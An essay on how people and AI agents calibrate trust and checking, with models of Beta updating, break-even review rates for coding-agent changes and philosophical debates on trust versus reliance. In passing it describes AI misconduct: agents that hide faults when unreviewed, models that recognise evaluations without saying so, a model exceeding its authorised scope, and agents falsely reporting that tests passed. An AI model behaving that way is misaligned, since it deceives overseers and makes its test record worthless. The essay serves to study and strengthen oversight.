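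They then modelled a population of 100 players who tend to copy strategies that earn more. Besides the two trust-based strategies and Tit-for-Tat, players could always cooperate or always defect. The games included the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt (which has the same structure as the Assurance Game) and the Snowdrift game, in which a player does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector.

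Trust-based cooperation was common in all three games, but it did not always increase the overall level of cooperation. It helped most where the temptation to defect was high, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It made little difference in the Snowdrift game and did not help in the Stag Hunt, where players who always cooperate can do well without giving up some of their payoff to check.

When players sometimes defected by mistake, trust increased cooperation even in the Stag Hunt. One error can lead two Tit-for-Tat players into a long series of retaliations. A trust-based player misses some of its partner's errors because it does not always check, so cooperation continues. The best amount of checking still depended on the game. Reducing checking from 25% to 4% increased cooperation in the Snowdrift game and the Stag Hunt but decreased it in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

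The model shows that checking less can benefit a player, but not that people actually check less. Perret and colleagues fixed the threshold and the rate of checking in advance, and a partner who loses a player's trust can never regain it. They do cite a repeated trust game in which people could find out what the other player had done. People checked less when this information cost money, and less in later rounds.

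### Trust between AI agents

In June 2026, Chen's *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) used the same measure on language models, with four agents playing a survival game repeatedly. Each agent knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes if an agent volunteers a password made up of all four answers. Agents can see who has endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. An agent can spend one of its four coins to look at another agent's puzzle and solve it independently. An agent that volunteers a wrong password dies, and if nobody volunteers in a round, the game eliminates one agent at random. Three agents ran the model under test, while the fourth followed a script that controlled when it was wrong.

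Some models check often no matter who their partners are. Chen therefore compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games, and counted only the reduction in checking relative to that version as trust. The table shows the average number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory | Scripted agent always right | Scripted agent wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
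| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

The first four models reduced their checking by roughly 60% to 85% when their partner was reliable. GPT-5.4-mini reduced it less, and Chen's main text and appendix differ on whether that drop is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash's checking hardly changed.

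A single failure in the first game made Opus and GPT-5.1 check more than they did with a faultless partner, though still less than with no memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much as it did with no memory. Sonnet checked equally often on average with and without the failure, although Chen describes the effect as general. Models could also lose trust they had already formed. When the scripted agent failed twice after three reliable games, Opus's checks rose from 1.33 to 2.51 per game and Sonnet's from 2.20 to 2.87.

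Models also differed in which agents they checked after the early failure. GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at the agent that had failed, compared with 7% when it had no memory. Opus and Sonnet still directed about a quarter of their checks at that agent, the share it would get if checks were spread evenly across the four puzzles.

Trust returned more slowly than it formed. Models checked a reliable partner less within a few games, but after an early failure, most had not returned to their lowest level of checking by the end of the eleven games. The timing of failures also affected which agents were checked. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the scripted agent when the failures came in the first two games, but only 24% when they came in the first and fifth. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks was nearly the same under both schedules, so the total alone would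 not have revealed this difference.

Chen's comparisons rule out some other explanations. For example, if the models had only learned that checks used a lot of resources, they would have cut them equally whether or not their partner had failed. But the total number of checks is a rough measure of trust in the scripted agent. Without memory, GPT-5.1 checked that agent's puzzle only about 0.2 times per game, so nearly all of its reduction must have come from checking the puzzles of its own copies less. GPT-5.1 may have come to trust the team's routine more than any one member. The samples were also small, with five runs per model for the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures.

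The agents that checked least did well in this game. GPT-5.1's survival rate across the games with failures was 84%, against 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nearly all of Flash's deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. But the game penalizes delay heavily, while the engineer loses only an hour by reading a change.

### Other reasons to check less

Suppose a company's log shows that an engineer has stopped reading the agent's changes. She may have come to think that the rate of hidden faults is below 0.28%, the threshold above which reading was worthwhile. But her opinion of the agent may be unchanged. She may still put the rate at 1% and have stopped because the threshold is now higher than that. It is 3.2% if she now works on code where a hidden fault wastes 40 hours instead of 400, 1.1% if the change has to go out tonight and an hour is worth four ordinary hours to her, and 1.3%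 if she has moved to unfamiliar code and would catch only 20% of hidden faults.

Low trustworthiness can even reduce checking. Loi and colleagues describe a helper who forgets or ignores corrections, so supervising him has almost no effect. Someone who gives him only simple tasks may therefore leave him unsupervised, and might supervise him more if he became conscientious enough to learn from corrections.

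Some people don't check because they are careless. Taddeo contrasts two customers who let their banks pay their bills. One has read reviews of her bank and seen it pay the bills correctly, while the other picked a bank indiscriminately to avoid thinking about bills. Neither supervises the bank, so a record of how often they check on it would make them look equally trusting.

Loi and colleagues therefore recommend comparing degrees of trust only where the context, the possible gain and the possible loss are the same. For the engineer, this means keeping constant the time it takes to read a change, the share of faults that reading catches, the harm a fault would do and her other options. A researcher could give her similar changes from two agents on the same afternoon, with the same deadline. If she read nine out of ten changes from one agent and two out of ten from the other, a difference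 in trust would be a likely explanation.

Even then, her behaviour would not reveal exactly what she believes. If she weighs costs and benefits as the model assumes, merging a change unread implies only that she puts the chance of a hidden fault below 0.28%, and her estimate could be 0.2% or 0.02%. She may also read less of one agent's work out of habit, or because she has what Nguyen calls an unquestioning attitude towards it. The researcher could ask her how likely she thinks a hidden fault is in each agent's code. If she gave the same answer for both, different expectations could not explain why she read only one agent's changes.

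## Representing uncertainty and learning from experience

Whether the engineer should read the agent's changes depends on her estimate of how often it leaves a hidden fault. The model does not yet include how sure she is of that estimate or how experience should change it.

### Trust and certainty

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we would not need to trust people if we had a guarantee that they would not fail us. Someone who feels certain still needs trust because, as Bauer pointed out, the feeling may be mistaken. Even so, a model that learns should avoid probabilities of exactly 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, cannot lower a probability of 1, because someone who holds it has ruled out every observation that would count against it. Yet an engineer who says she is 100% sure of her agent will probably lose confidence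 if it deletes a database, so it is more realistic to treat her "100%" as a probability just below 1, rounded up.

### Three sources of uncertainty

The engineer may be unsure whether the agent can write a sound change of this kind. She may also be unsure what it is disposed to do, such as whether it will report a failed test or hide it. And she may not know whether this change resembles the ones she or the vendor tested the agent on. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish a partner's competence from its willingness to cooperate, and warn against confusing unreliability with strategic deception.

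Ability and disposition both enter the model through the conjecture c, the probability the engineer assigns to each thing the agent might deliver. But c also depends on her own action, which matters more for disposition than for ability. An agent that cannot write some kinds of query will fail whether or not she reads its work, whereas an agent disposed to cut corners may do so only when it expects nobody to check.

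Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that her agent is of the second kind and leaves a hidden fault in half of the changes it expects nobody to read. If she tells it that she will read everything, both kinds of agent deliver clean work, so even a thousand clean changes don't change her 1% estimate. Once she announces that she has stopped reading, the risk of a hidden fault from this source alone is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5% per change, above the break-even rate of 0.28%. Unannounced checks are far more informative. If the agent expects no review and her reading catches 90% of hidden faults, finding no faults in ten changes reduces her estimate from 1% to less than 0.003%.

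The third source affects how much she can learn from the agent's record about c for the current change. It can also affect F, the chance that each kind of change leads to a good outcome. For instance, the automatic tests may catch fewer open faults in an unfamiliar part of the product.

### Why one probability is too little

Suppose one agent has succeeded in 9 of 10 changes and another in 900 of 1,000. Both have a success rate of 90%, but the engineer has much more evidence about the second agent. A Beta distribution can represent this difference. It uses two numbers, α for evidence of success and β for evidence of failure, to describe how plausible she finds each possible success rate.

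She can update it as follows:

1. Before she sees any results, she sets α = 1 and β = 1. This is the uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible.
2. She adds 1 to α after each success and 1 to β after each failure.
3. Her estimate of the chance that the next change succeeds is the mean, m = α/(α + β).
4. The spread of her belief, measured by its standard deviation, is √(m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1)).

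After 9 successes and 1 failure, α is 10 and β is 2, so her estimate is 10/12, or about 0.83, with a spread of 0.10. After 900 successes and 100 failures, her estimate is 0.90 with a spread of 0.01.

For a single merge with fixed gains and losses, the spread makes no difference, because the expected value depends only on the mean. The spread matters when she expects to use the agent again, because it affects how much she learns from each result. One more failure would lower her estimate for the first agent from 0.83 to 0.77, but her estimate for the second by only 0.001. She can also use the spread to judge how risky a general policy would be. If she needs a success rate of at least 0.71 to merge changes unread, there is a 13% chance that the first agent's true rate is too low, and practically no chance that the second's is. People may also dislike ambiguity for its own sake, which is one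 proposed explanation of why they mind betrayal more than bad luck.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

The computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed subjective logic, a way of calculating with opinions that include ignorance. As Jøsang, in *Belief Calculus*, explains, an opinion divides a total of 1 among belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. With r successes and s failures,

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

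A fourth number, the base rate a, is the probability one would assign without any evidence. The estimate for the next case is b + au. In Jøsang's example, someone draws 7 red balls and 1 black ball from an urn. Her belief that a ball will be red is 0.7, her disbelief is 0.1 and her uncertainty is 0.2. With a base rate of 0.5, she puts the chance that the next ball is red at 0.8.

With that base rate, opinions contain the same information as the Beta distributions above, so subjective logic does not lead to different estimates. But it makes ignorance easier to see:

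| The agent's record | Estimate | Spread | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes yet | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 of 100 succeeded | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 9 of 10 succeeded | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 900 of 1,000 succeeded | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

A single probability doesn't distinguish the first two agents. The opinions show that the engineer has good reason to distrust the agent that fails half the time, but neither trusts nor distrusts the new one. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) calls this kind of uncertainty "second order" because it concerns the probability itself. When u is 0, an opinion is an ordinary probability.

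*CRiDiT* (2026) uses subjective logic to track a user's trust in an AI system while she works with it. The software sets her initial opinion from a questionnaire, then counts each recommendation she accepts or rejects as evidence about her trust. The starting values are questionable because a low questionnaire score gives an uncertainty of 0.5 and a high score gives 0.15, so the software treats a user who firmly distrusts the system as if she were undecided. It also counts every acceptance as a sign of trust, although a user may accept a recommendation because she is in a hurry.

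### How many clean changes are enough

The engineer can now work out how long a record she needs before she stops reading. Starting from a uniform prior, if she has seen n changes without a hidden fault, the probability that the true rate is above some value h is

(1 − h)^(n + 1).

To be 95% confident that hidden faults are rarer than the break-even rate, she needs this probability to be at most 0.05. With h at 0.281%, that takes about 1,064 clean changes in a row.

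The uniform prior is very pessimistic here because it implies that half of all changes contain a hidden fault. But a better prior does not help much. If she starts with an estimate of 1% and gives it the weight of 100 earlier changes, she still needs about 965.

She needs fewer clean changes if she only wants the best result on average. Reading stops being worthwhile once her mean estimate falls below the break-even rate, which happens after 354 clean changes if she starts from a uniform prior. At that point there is still a 37% chance that the true rate is above break-even, so she should use the larger number if she wants to be confident that the agent is safe to leave alone.

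Both numbers hold only if she would have found any hidden fault. She catches only 90% of them by reading, so she needs to read about 1,180 changes to reach 95% confidence. At an hour each, that is nearly 30 working weeks. Merging changes and waiting for complaints would be easier, but hidden faults pass every test and corrupt data slowly. Even from ten thousand unread changes that passed the tests, she would learn almost nothing about these faults until the damage came to light.

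An agent can therefore earn trust only if someone checks its work first, even if trusting it later means checking less. The engineer does not have to do all the checking herself, since ten colleagues who each read 118 changes would produce the same evidence, provided they used the same version of the agent on similar code. She should not stop completely once she is confident, because she would gather no new evidence and would not notice if the agent got worse. She could keep reading a few changes chosen at random, without telling the agent which.

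### When a record misleads

The calculation treats every change as a draw from the same distribution, but an update to the agent breaks that assumption. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. Without the safeguards used in the released product, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Judging Astra by Sol's record would have been far too pessimistic on this point, but an update can just as easily make an old record too optimistic.

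A modeler can allow for updates to a system by discounting old evidence. Suppose the engineer has seen 1,064 clean changes and thinks that a quarter of this evidence still applies to the new version. She then has the equivalent of 266 clean changes, and her mean estimate of the hidden-fault rate rises from about 0.09% to 0.37%. She should resume reading changes until she has seen 88 more clean ones. The one-quarter figure is a guess, but so is counting the whole record, which is less plausible after a major update.

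The engineer should also discount the record when inputs are unfamiliar. For example, a record on code with automatic tests is weaker evidence about code without them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in a clarification added in September, warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Repeated tests can also provide less evidence than expected from their number. Anthropic said it withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often remarked that it was being tested and the set consisted of many similar variants of three scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025). Even if the model had not noticed it was being tested, a hundred variants of one scenario would have provided much less evidence than a hundred independent observations.

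When a model recognises a test, its record may show only how it behaves in tests, as with the agent in the earlier example, which worked carefully whenever it expected a review. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 recognised evaluations at significant rates and that its output did not always mention this. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned such recognition significantly more often than earlier models had. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found signs of test recognition in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

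This weakens the evidence from OpenAI's test. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the situation was contrived and that Astra recognised it as a test in at least half of the runs. Astra also behaved well in the other runs, which is some evidence in its favour. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so nobody knows how many of those other runs Astra also recognised as tests.

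In subjective logic, such findings should mainly move belief into uncertainty, because they weaken the evidence from good test results without showing that a model behaves badly outside tests. Anthropic made a similar adjustment in 2026, when it raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

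### How people revise their trust

Beta updating describes how an ideal trustor would learn. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compares this with what people do. In the study, 240 Americans worked with a simulated AI system on three tasks. The system was right 30% of the time at finding grammar errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to let the AI answer, learned whether it had been right, and estimated the chance that its next answer would be correct.

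The researchers also asked participants in advance how a single right or wrong answer would change their estimate. This shows how much weight participants gave to their starting belief. For example, someone who would go from 60% to 64% after one right answer gives the 60% the weight of nine earlier observations. Under Beta updating, a wrong answer should lower that person's estimate from 60% to 54%.

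On average, participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Beta updating predicts, so this person would have gone down to about 57%. They also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. A final estimate 10 points higher in one task went with a starting estimate 3 to 4 points higher in the next. Biswas and colleagues regard this as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since participants knew they were dealing with the same system and could reasonably expect a system that is good at one task to be somewhat better at others.

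The average also combines two different patterns. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change at all after feedback, while those that did change moved about 95% as far as Beta updating predicts. Participants were more likely to change their estimate when the result was further from what they had expected. Some people may have learned something without changing their estimate, because someone whose belief falls from 70% to 69% may not bother to move a slider. Still, a model in which everyone always takes half a step would describe few of the individual responses.

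Other researchers have found that trust falls faster than it rises. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites an experiment in which people's trust in a robot grew gradually and dropped by more after each mistake. Beta updating predicts this pattern for any trustee that people expect to succeed. If the current estimate is m and the evidence is worth n observations, a success raises the estimate by (1 − m)/(n + 1) and a failure lowers it by m/(n + 1). When m is 0.8, a failure therefore changes the estimate four times as much as a success.

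The figures in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) fit the formula surprisingly well. Participants' average trust in a delivery robot was 65.3 before they worked with it and 76.5 after it succeeded. The robot then failed, made a sad face and apologised, which restored 44% of the lost trust and brought the score to 65.6, so trust must have fallen to about 57 after the failure. If we read the scores as percentages, the rise after the success implies that the starting belief carried as much weight as about two observations, and Beta updating then predicts a fall to 58. One match is weak evidence, especially since a trust score is not a probability, but it shows that a large drop after a failure need not be an overreaction.

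The recovery is harder to explain because the robot had not succeeded at anything between the failure and the apology, so a model that counts only successes and failures predicts no change. A modeler could treat the apology as evidence that the robot will do better next time, but would then need to specify how much weight to give that evidence. The effect was weaker after a second failure, when the apology restored 38% of the loss.

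Beta updating also predicts that each further failure in a row does less damage than the one before. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites a study of robots that found this. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), trust kept falling as people detected more misleading explanations from an AI system, from 4.1 after one to nearly 2.0 after ten in a row, and recovered after runs of honest ones. However, Beta updating depends only on counts of events, so it cannot reproduce the effect of timing in Chen's experiments, where some AI models singled out a partner for checks more when its failures came close together. Checking more after clustered failures is sensible if a trustee can change, because a cluster may mean it has become worse.

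All these comparisons depend on people finding out when the AI is wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people don't. Students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four discussions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

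When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, 95% accepted the model's final answer if it had always been right before, and 61% did so if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. Beta updating predicts that a track record will not affect people who cannot observe it. The students without feedback were in the same position as an engineer who merges changes unread and never hears about the hidden faults.

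The 61% is more surprising. Someone who starts from a uniform prior and sees four wrong answers should put the chance that the fifth is right at 1 in 6. With only two answers to choose from, she should pick the opposite of the model's answer. The students may have started with a high opinion of the model. If they had expected it to be right 80% of the time, and given that prior the weight of ten observations, four errors would have lowered their estimate to 57%. Accepting the model's answer would still have made sense on a question they were unsure about.

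The model's arguments also influenced students independently of its record. In a later experiment, the fifth question was one students had answered correctly and with great confidence. After four errors, 21% of those who discussed it with the model gave up their correct answer, compared with 6% of those who saw only a one-line hint. A count of past successes and failures does not capture how persuasive the current argument is. An engineer may likewise merge a change because the agent's report is convincing, even though the agent's record gives her little reason to.

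Students who had feedback noticed that the unhelpful model was often wrong, but they could not tell why. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the likelihood that it had made errors at 5.7 and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to mislead them, which was the true explanation, at 5.9. A Beta distribution does not distinguish these causes either, because an honest mistake and a deliberately wrong answer each add 1 to β. To represent the difference, a modeler would have to keep separate counts for ability and disposition, and the engineer would have to find out which one caused each failure.

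## Deciding whether motive and betrayal belong in the model

Suppose a coding agent falsely reports that every test has passed, and this does no more damage than an honest mistake would. The model treats the two failures alike. Many people would react more strongly to the false report, and many philosophers think such reactions separate trust from reliance. If they are right that trust requires goodwill, a commitment or the possibility of betrayal, a model built on the four shared features describes reliance rather than trust, and people may be unable to trust AI.

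This dispute is partly about what the word "trust" should cover and partly about behaviour. An engineer who can feel betrayed might demand a higher chance of success before she merges a change, or draw wider conclusions after a failure.

### Trusting AI or only relying on it

*In AI We Trust: Ethics, Artificial Intelligence, and Reliability* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Ryan was responding to a European Commission expert group that wanted the technology itself, as well as its makers, to be trustworthy. Ryan sets five conditions for trust. The person trusting must have confidence in the trustee, think it competent, be vulnerable to it, be open to betrayal by it, and expect it to act from goodwill or because it ought to. In Ryan's view, AI can meet only the first three, because it has no feelings and so cannot be moved by the thought that someone is counting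 on it, and because it cannot be held responsible for what it does.

Ryan illustrates the point about betrayal with a story from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. His wife needs to get to hospital, but the robot refuses to drive through a red light and resists when he tries to take over. Tavani feels let down but admits it would be unfair to say the robot betrayed him, because its programming left it no alternative.

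AI satisfies definitions of trust that require only a prediction, but Ryan regards these as definitions of reliance. One reason, taken from Onora O'Neill, is that people with the same evidence should agree on how reliable someone is but may differ in whether they trust him. People also make peace treaties with those who have broken earlier promises. These examples show that trust can depart from a person's record, but not that it is something other than a prediction, because two engineers with different priors will also give different estimates after seeing the same ten changes.

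Ryan's other, more practical worry is that if we call a car trustworthy, its manufacturer may blame the car's decisions for a crash and escape responsibility. But trusting one party does not have to free others from responsibility. Patients trust or distrust their surgeons, even though the hospital may have to answer for the surgeons' mistakes.

In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) reaches the same conclusion as Ryan about AI in medicine. Ryan was writing about systems built for specific tasks, and a coding agent in 2026 handles far more varied work. But that greater range alone does not answer the argument, which depends on whether a system can care about anyone or bear responsibility.

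Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, defend trust in AI partly by appealing to ordinary speech. People say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one. Anyone who makes betrayal essential to trust has to explain why so many speakers are mistaken. Kelp and Simion also point to the American motto "In God we trust", since believers who think God could never betray them still say they trust him. These examples are good evidence about how people use the word "trust", but they do not show that trust in a car and trust in a friend are the same attitude. A philosopher could accept both uses and still be interested only in the second.

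### Obligations without a mind

The same two philosophers, Simion and Kelp, had already offered a definition that doesn't require goodwill. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023), they define a trustee as trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet its obligations, and say that an artefact has obligations because it has functions. Its design function comes from its designers' intentions. Its etiological function is whatever earlier examples of its kind did that explains why people keep making them. A knife usually has the function of cutting in both senses.

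The two functions can conflict. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-diagnostic system whose design prevents it from recognising the simplest tumours. It does everything its design requires, so if an AI system's commitments came from its design alone, it would rate as highly as a system that finds those tumours. But cancer-diagnostic systems continue to exist because they find tumours, and Simion and Kelp give this history priority over the design.

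Their account also gives a reason for the lists of properties, such as fairness and explainability, that governments and companies use to define trustworthy AI. A property belongs on a system's list if the system needs it to fulfil its function. A credit-scoring system should be explainable, because applicants need to know how to improve their scores. A diagnostic system may need to explain less to patients, who would understand little of the explanation.

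J. Adam Carter objected that a system can fulfil its function and still deserve no trust. His example is YouTube's recommender system, which might be excellent at keeping people watching while spreading conspiracy theories. Rune Nyrup raised a similar worry. Kelp and Simion reply that the recommender would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching, and that this is the right result. Their reply is consistent, but it doesn't help a viewer who wants accurate information. The engineer has the same problem. If coding agents stay on the market because engineers accept their changes, their etiological function might be to win acceptance, and a persuasive false report would help fulfil it. She needs to know whether the agent will do her task, whatever its function is.

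Another critic, Dong-yong Choi, denies that having a function creates an obligation. Kelp and Simion answer that functional norms apply only to an item working in normal conditions, so a satellite navigation device that nobody installs violates no norm. This answer clarifies what the norms require, but it does not explain why breaking them is more than a malfunction.

Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) share this doubt. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, they remark briefly that they are not convinced a tool can have the sort of commitments and obligations that would make it trustworthy. Their subject is honesty, and they define an honest act as one that gives another person reason to trust the agent to cooperate in their shared activity. Since they take trusting someone to be a way of treating him as a person, they conclude that only systems we can aptly treat as persons can be honest or dishonest.

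They show that developers' plans differ, but do not decide whether any AI system qualifies. Anthropic's constitution describes its model Claude much as one would describe a person. Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" is meant to have no agency, so they think it could be reliable but never honest. They conclude that a developer cannot argue both that a system is safe because it has no agency and that it is safe because it is honest.

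They also argue that what honesty requires depends on the speaker's role, and that nobody has settled which roles AI systems play. A lawyer who leaves out facts that would hurt her client is not being dishonest as a lawyer. An engineer might set up one agent to argue for a change and another to find its faults. If the first agent leaves out a weakness, it is doing its job, but the same omission in a report to the engineer would be a reason for distrust. This matters for any model that includes what the trustor thinks the trustee *should* do, because two engineers may agree about what an agent will do but disagree about what it should do.

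Kelp and Simion go further and argue that AI may be able to betray us. In their view, people feel betrayed when someone breaks a normative expectation and disappointed when only a prediction fails. They hold that an AI system's functions justify normative expectations, so its failures could count as betrayals. But by their account a heart also has a function and ought to beat at a certain rate. A patient with heart disease still has no grounds for complaint against his heart. Functional norms can justify the judgement that something is not working as it should, but betrayal seems to require more than that.

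Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, tries to avoid the dispute by starting from reliance. Every attempt to define trust as reliance plus an extra factor has counterexamples even in trust between people, so Ferrario thinks applying any such definition to machines needs its own defence. People should want their reliance on AI to be appropriate, efficient, and based on what the system can do. Ferrario treats trust as a measure of this efficiency. Trust is high when the user does little monitoring or is very confident that the system is reliable.

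This is a fair challenge to Ryan, who takes the standard for trust from relationships between people. It also makes trust measurable. The drawback is that any reliance then implies some trust, even if the engineer expects the change to fail.

### Betrayal by the makers

Even if an AI system cannot betray anyone, the people who develop or deploy it can. Ryan gives the example of eBay, where buyers rely on the website and its algorithms to work but trust the company to protect them from fraud. If an algorithm harms buyers, its developers or those who deployed it broke the trust by failing to prevent the harm. Ryan also argues that a passenger who resents an airline's poor service resents the airline as a whole, so her trust in the airline does not show that she trusts each of its parts, human or artificial.

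Fei Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, combines the two attitudes, arguing that we can trust a network that includes AI if the technology is reliable and the people and institutions involved are trustworthy. Kelp and Simion reply that a network can treat some groups unjustly even if everyone in it means well and every machine works. A modeler can account for this by estimating how the whole service performs instead of inferring it from the parts.

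*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) treats trust as part of human relationships, not as a property that engineers can build into a system and certify. It draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person becomes a person through relationships with others. On this view, people who use an AI system enter an indirect relationship with its developers, deployers and regulators, who owe them honesty and respect. Designers violate those duties if they encourage users to rely on the system too much or to become attached to it. As a remedy, the paper proposes long-term collaboration between developers and the communities that will use the system.

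Amugongo and colleagues also note that people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may reasonably distrust a system that meets every official standard. The model can represent some of this distrust. If a vendor concealed a data leak last year, the engineer has reason to doubt its claims about the new agent and should lower her estimate. The model cannot represent mutual duties or a developer's relationship with a whole community, because it covers one person's decision about one task.

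The engineer's prediction can be about the agent while her complaint is against the vendor. Suppose the vendor knows that its agent sometimes claims to have run tests that it skipped. If the vendor warned her, she has little to complain about. If it advertised the reports as accurate, she can reasonably feel betrayed by the vendor, even though the agent behaved the same way. The model would then have one term for what she expects of the agent and another for what she thinks the vendor owes her. If the agent is merely faulty, she can switch to another of the vendor's products, but if the vendor misled her, she has reason to avoid them all.

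### Better odds from a person than from chance

Whether betrayal belongs in a model of behaviour depends on whether people act differently to avoid it. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, tested this by offering people a choice between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid $15 or $8. There were three versions:

- In the simplest, chance decided the gamble and nobody else was affected.
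- In another, chance still decided, but a second person received $10 if the first took the certain sum, $15 if the gamble went well for the first person, and $22 if it went badly.
- In the trust game, the payoffs were the same, but the second person chose the result, and so could gain $7 by leaving the first with only $8.

Participants stated the lowest probability of getting $15 at which they would take the gamble. They got the gamble only if the actual probability, which they did not know, was at least that high. In the trust game, the actual probability was the share of second players who chose the $15 split, which was 9 of 31, or about 0.29. The experimenters used the same probability when chance decided the outcome. Taking the gamble means gaining $5 or losing $2 relative to the certain $10, so by Coleman's condition someone who cares only about her average winnings should accept any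 probability above 2/7, also about 0.29.

| Who decides the gamble | Number of people choosing | Mean lowest acceptable probability | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, nobody else affected | 25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Chance, second person affected | 29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| The second person | 31 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

People demanded much better odds when a person decided. Concern about the other person's winnings does not explain this, because those winnings were the same in the last two versions. Bohnet and Zeckhauser concluded that losing to someone who breaks one's trust is worse than losing the money alone. If betrayal is as bad as losing another k dollars, the threshold rises from 2/7 to (2 + k)/(7 + k). The threshold of 0.54 when a person decided implies that k is about $3.90, while the threshold of 0.32 when chance decided implies about $0.35. The difference, about $3.50, is larger than the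 $2 they stood to lose.

*Betrayal Aversion*, a later study by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, used the same method in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. People were again generally less willing to take a risk on a person than on chance.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser also considered that people might dislike giving up control, having to judge a stranger, or depending on someone's kindness. They favored betrayal as the explanation because employers in other experiments had paid to punish employees who repaid a generous wage with little effort, which a dislike of losing control would not explain. That evidence is indirect. The choice of explanation matters for AI because a dislike of giving up control would extend to machines, while engineers who dislike betrayal might not mind a machine's failures in the same way.

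### Ambiguity as a rival explanation

*Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion* (Li, Turmunkh and Wakker, 2020) offers another explanation, which is that people often dislike ambiguity, meaning not knowing the probabilities they face. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's method was supposed to rule this out. Someone who states a threshold only has to decide whether she would accept each possible probability, so her guess about the actual probability should not matter.

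Li and colleagues reply that this holds only if people consider each possible probability separately, and experiments have repeatedly found that they do not. Participants chose a threshold before learning the probability, so they probably saw the choice as one complicated, uncertain prospect. Li and colleagues constructed examples in which people who don't mind betrayal, but have plausible beliefs and attitudes to ambiguity, give answers like those in the original experiment.

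They then ran an experiment with 248 students in Rotterdam. Each student faced one of three uncertain events: which letter was marked on a hidden card, which of three snacks a partner would choose, or which of three ways of dividing money a partner would choose in a trust game. The students compared bets on these events with lotteries whose odds they knew. For example, if a student finds a bet that pays €15 when the card is marked A as attractive as a 30% chance of €15, she gives A a value of 0.30. The values of an event happening and not happening add up to 1 for someone who neither likes nor dislikes ambiguity, and to less than 1 for someone who dislikes it.

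On average, the two values added up to 0.93 for the cards, 0.99 for the snacks and 1.05 for the trust game. Only the sum for the cards differed significantly from 1, so the students disliked uncertainty about a card but not about a person, even one who could betray them.

The trust game did make the students less sensitive to likelihood. For someone neutral about ambiguity, a bet that covers two of the three possibilities should be worth 0.33 more, on average, than a bet that covers one. For the students, the difference was about 0.27 with the cards and snacks and 0.24 in the trust game. They therefore tended to prefer betting on a person when success was unlikely and on nature when success was likely. If engineers treat AI agents this way, they will react too little to the difference between an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and one that succeeds 95% of the time.

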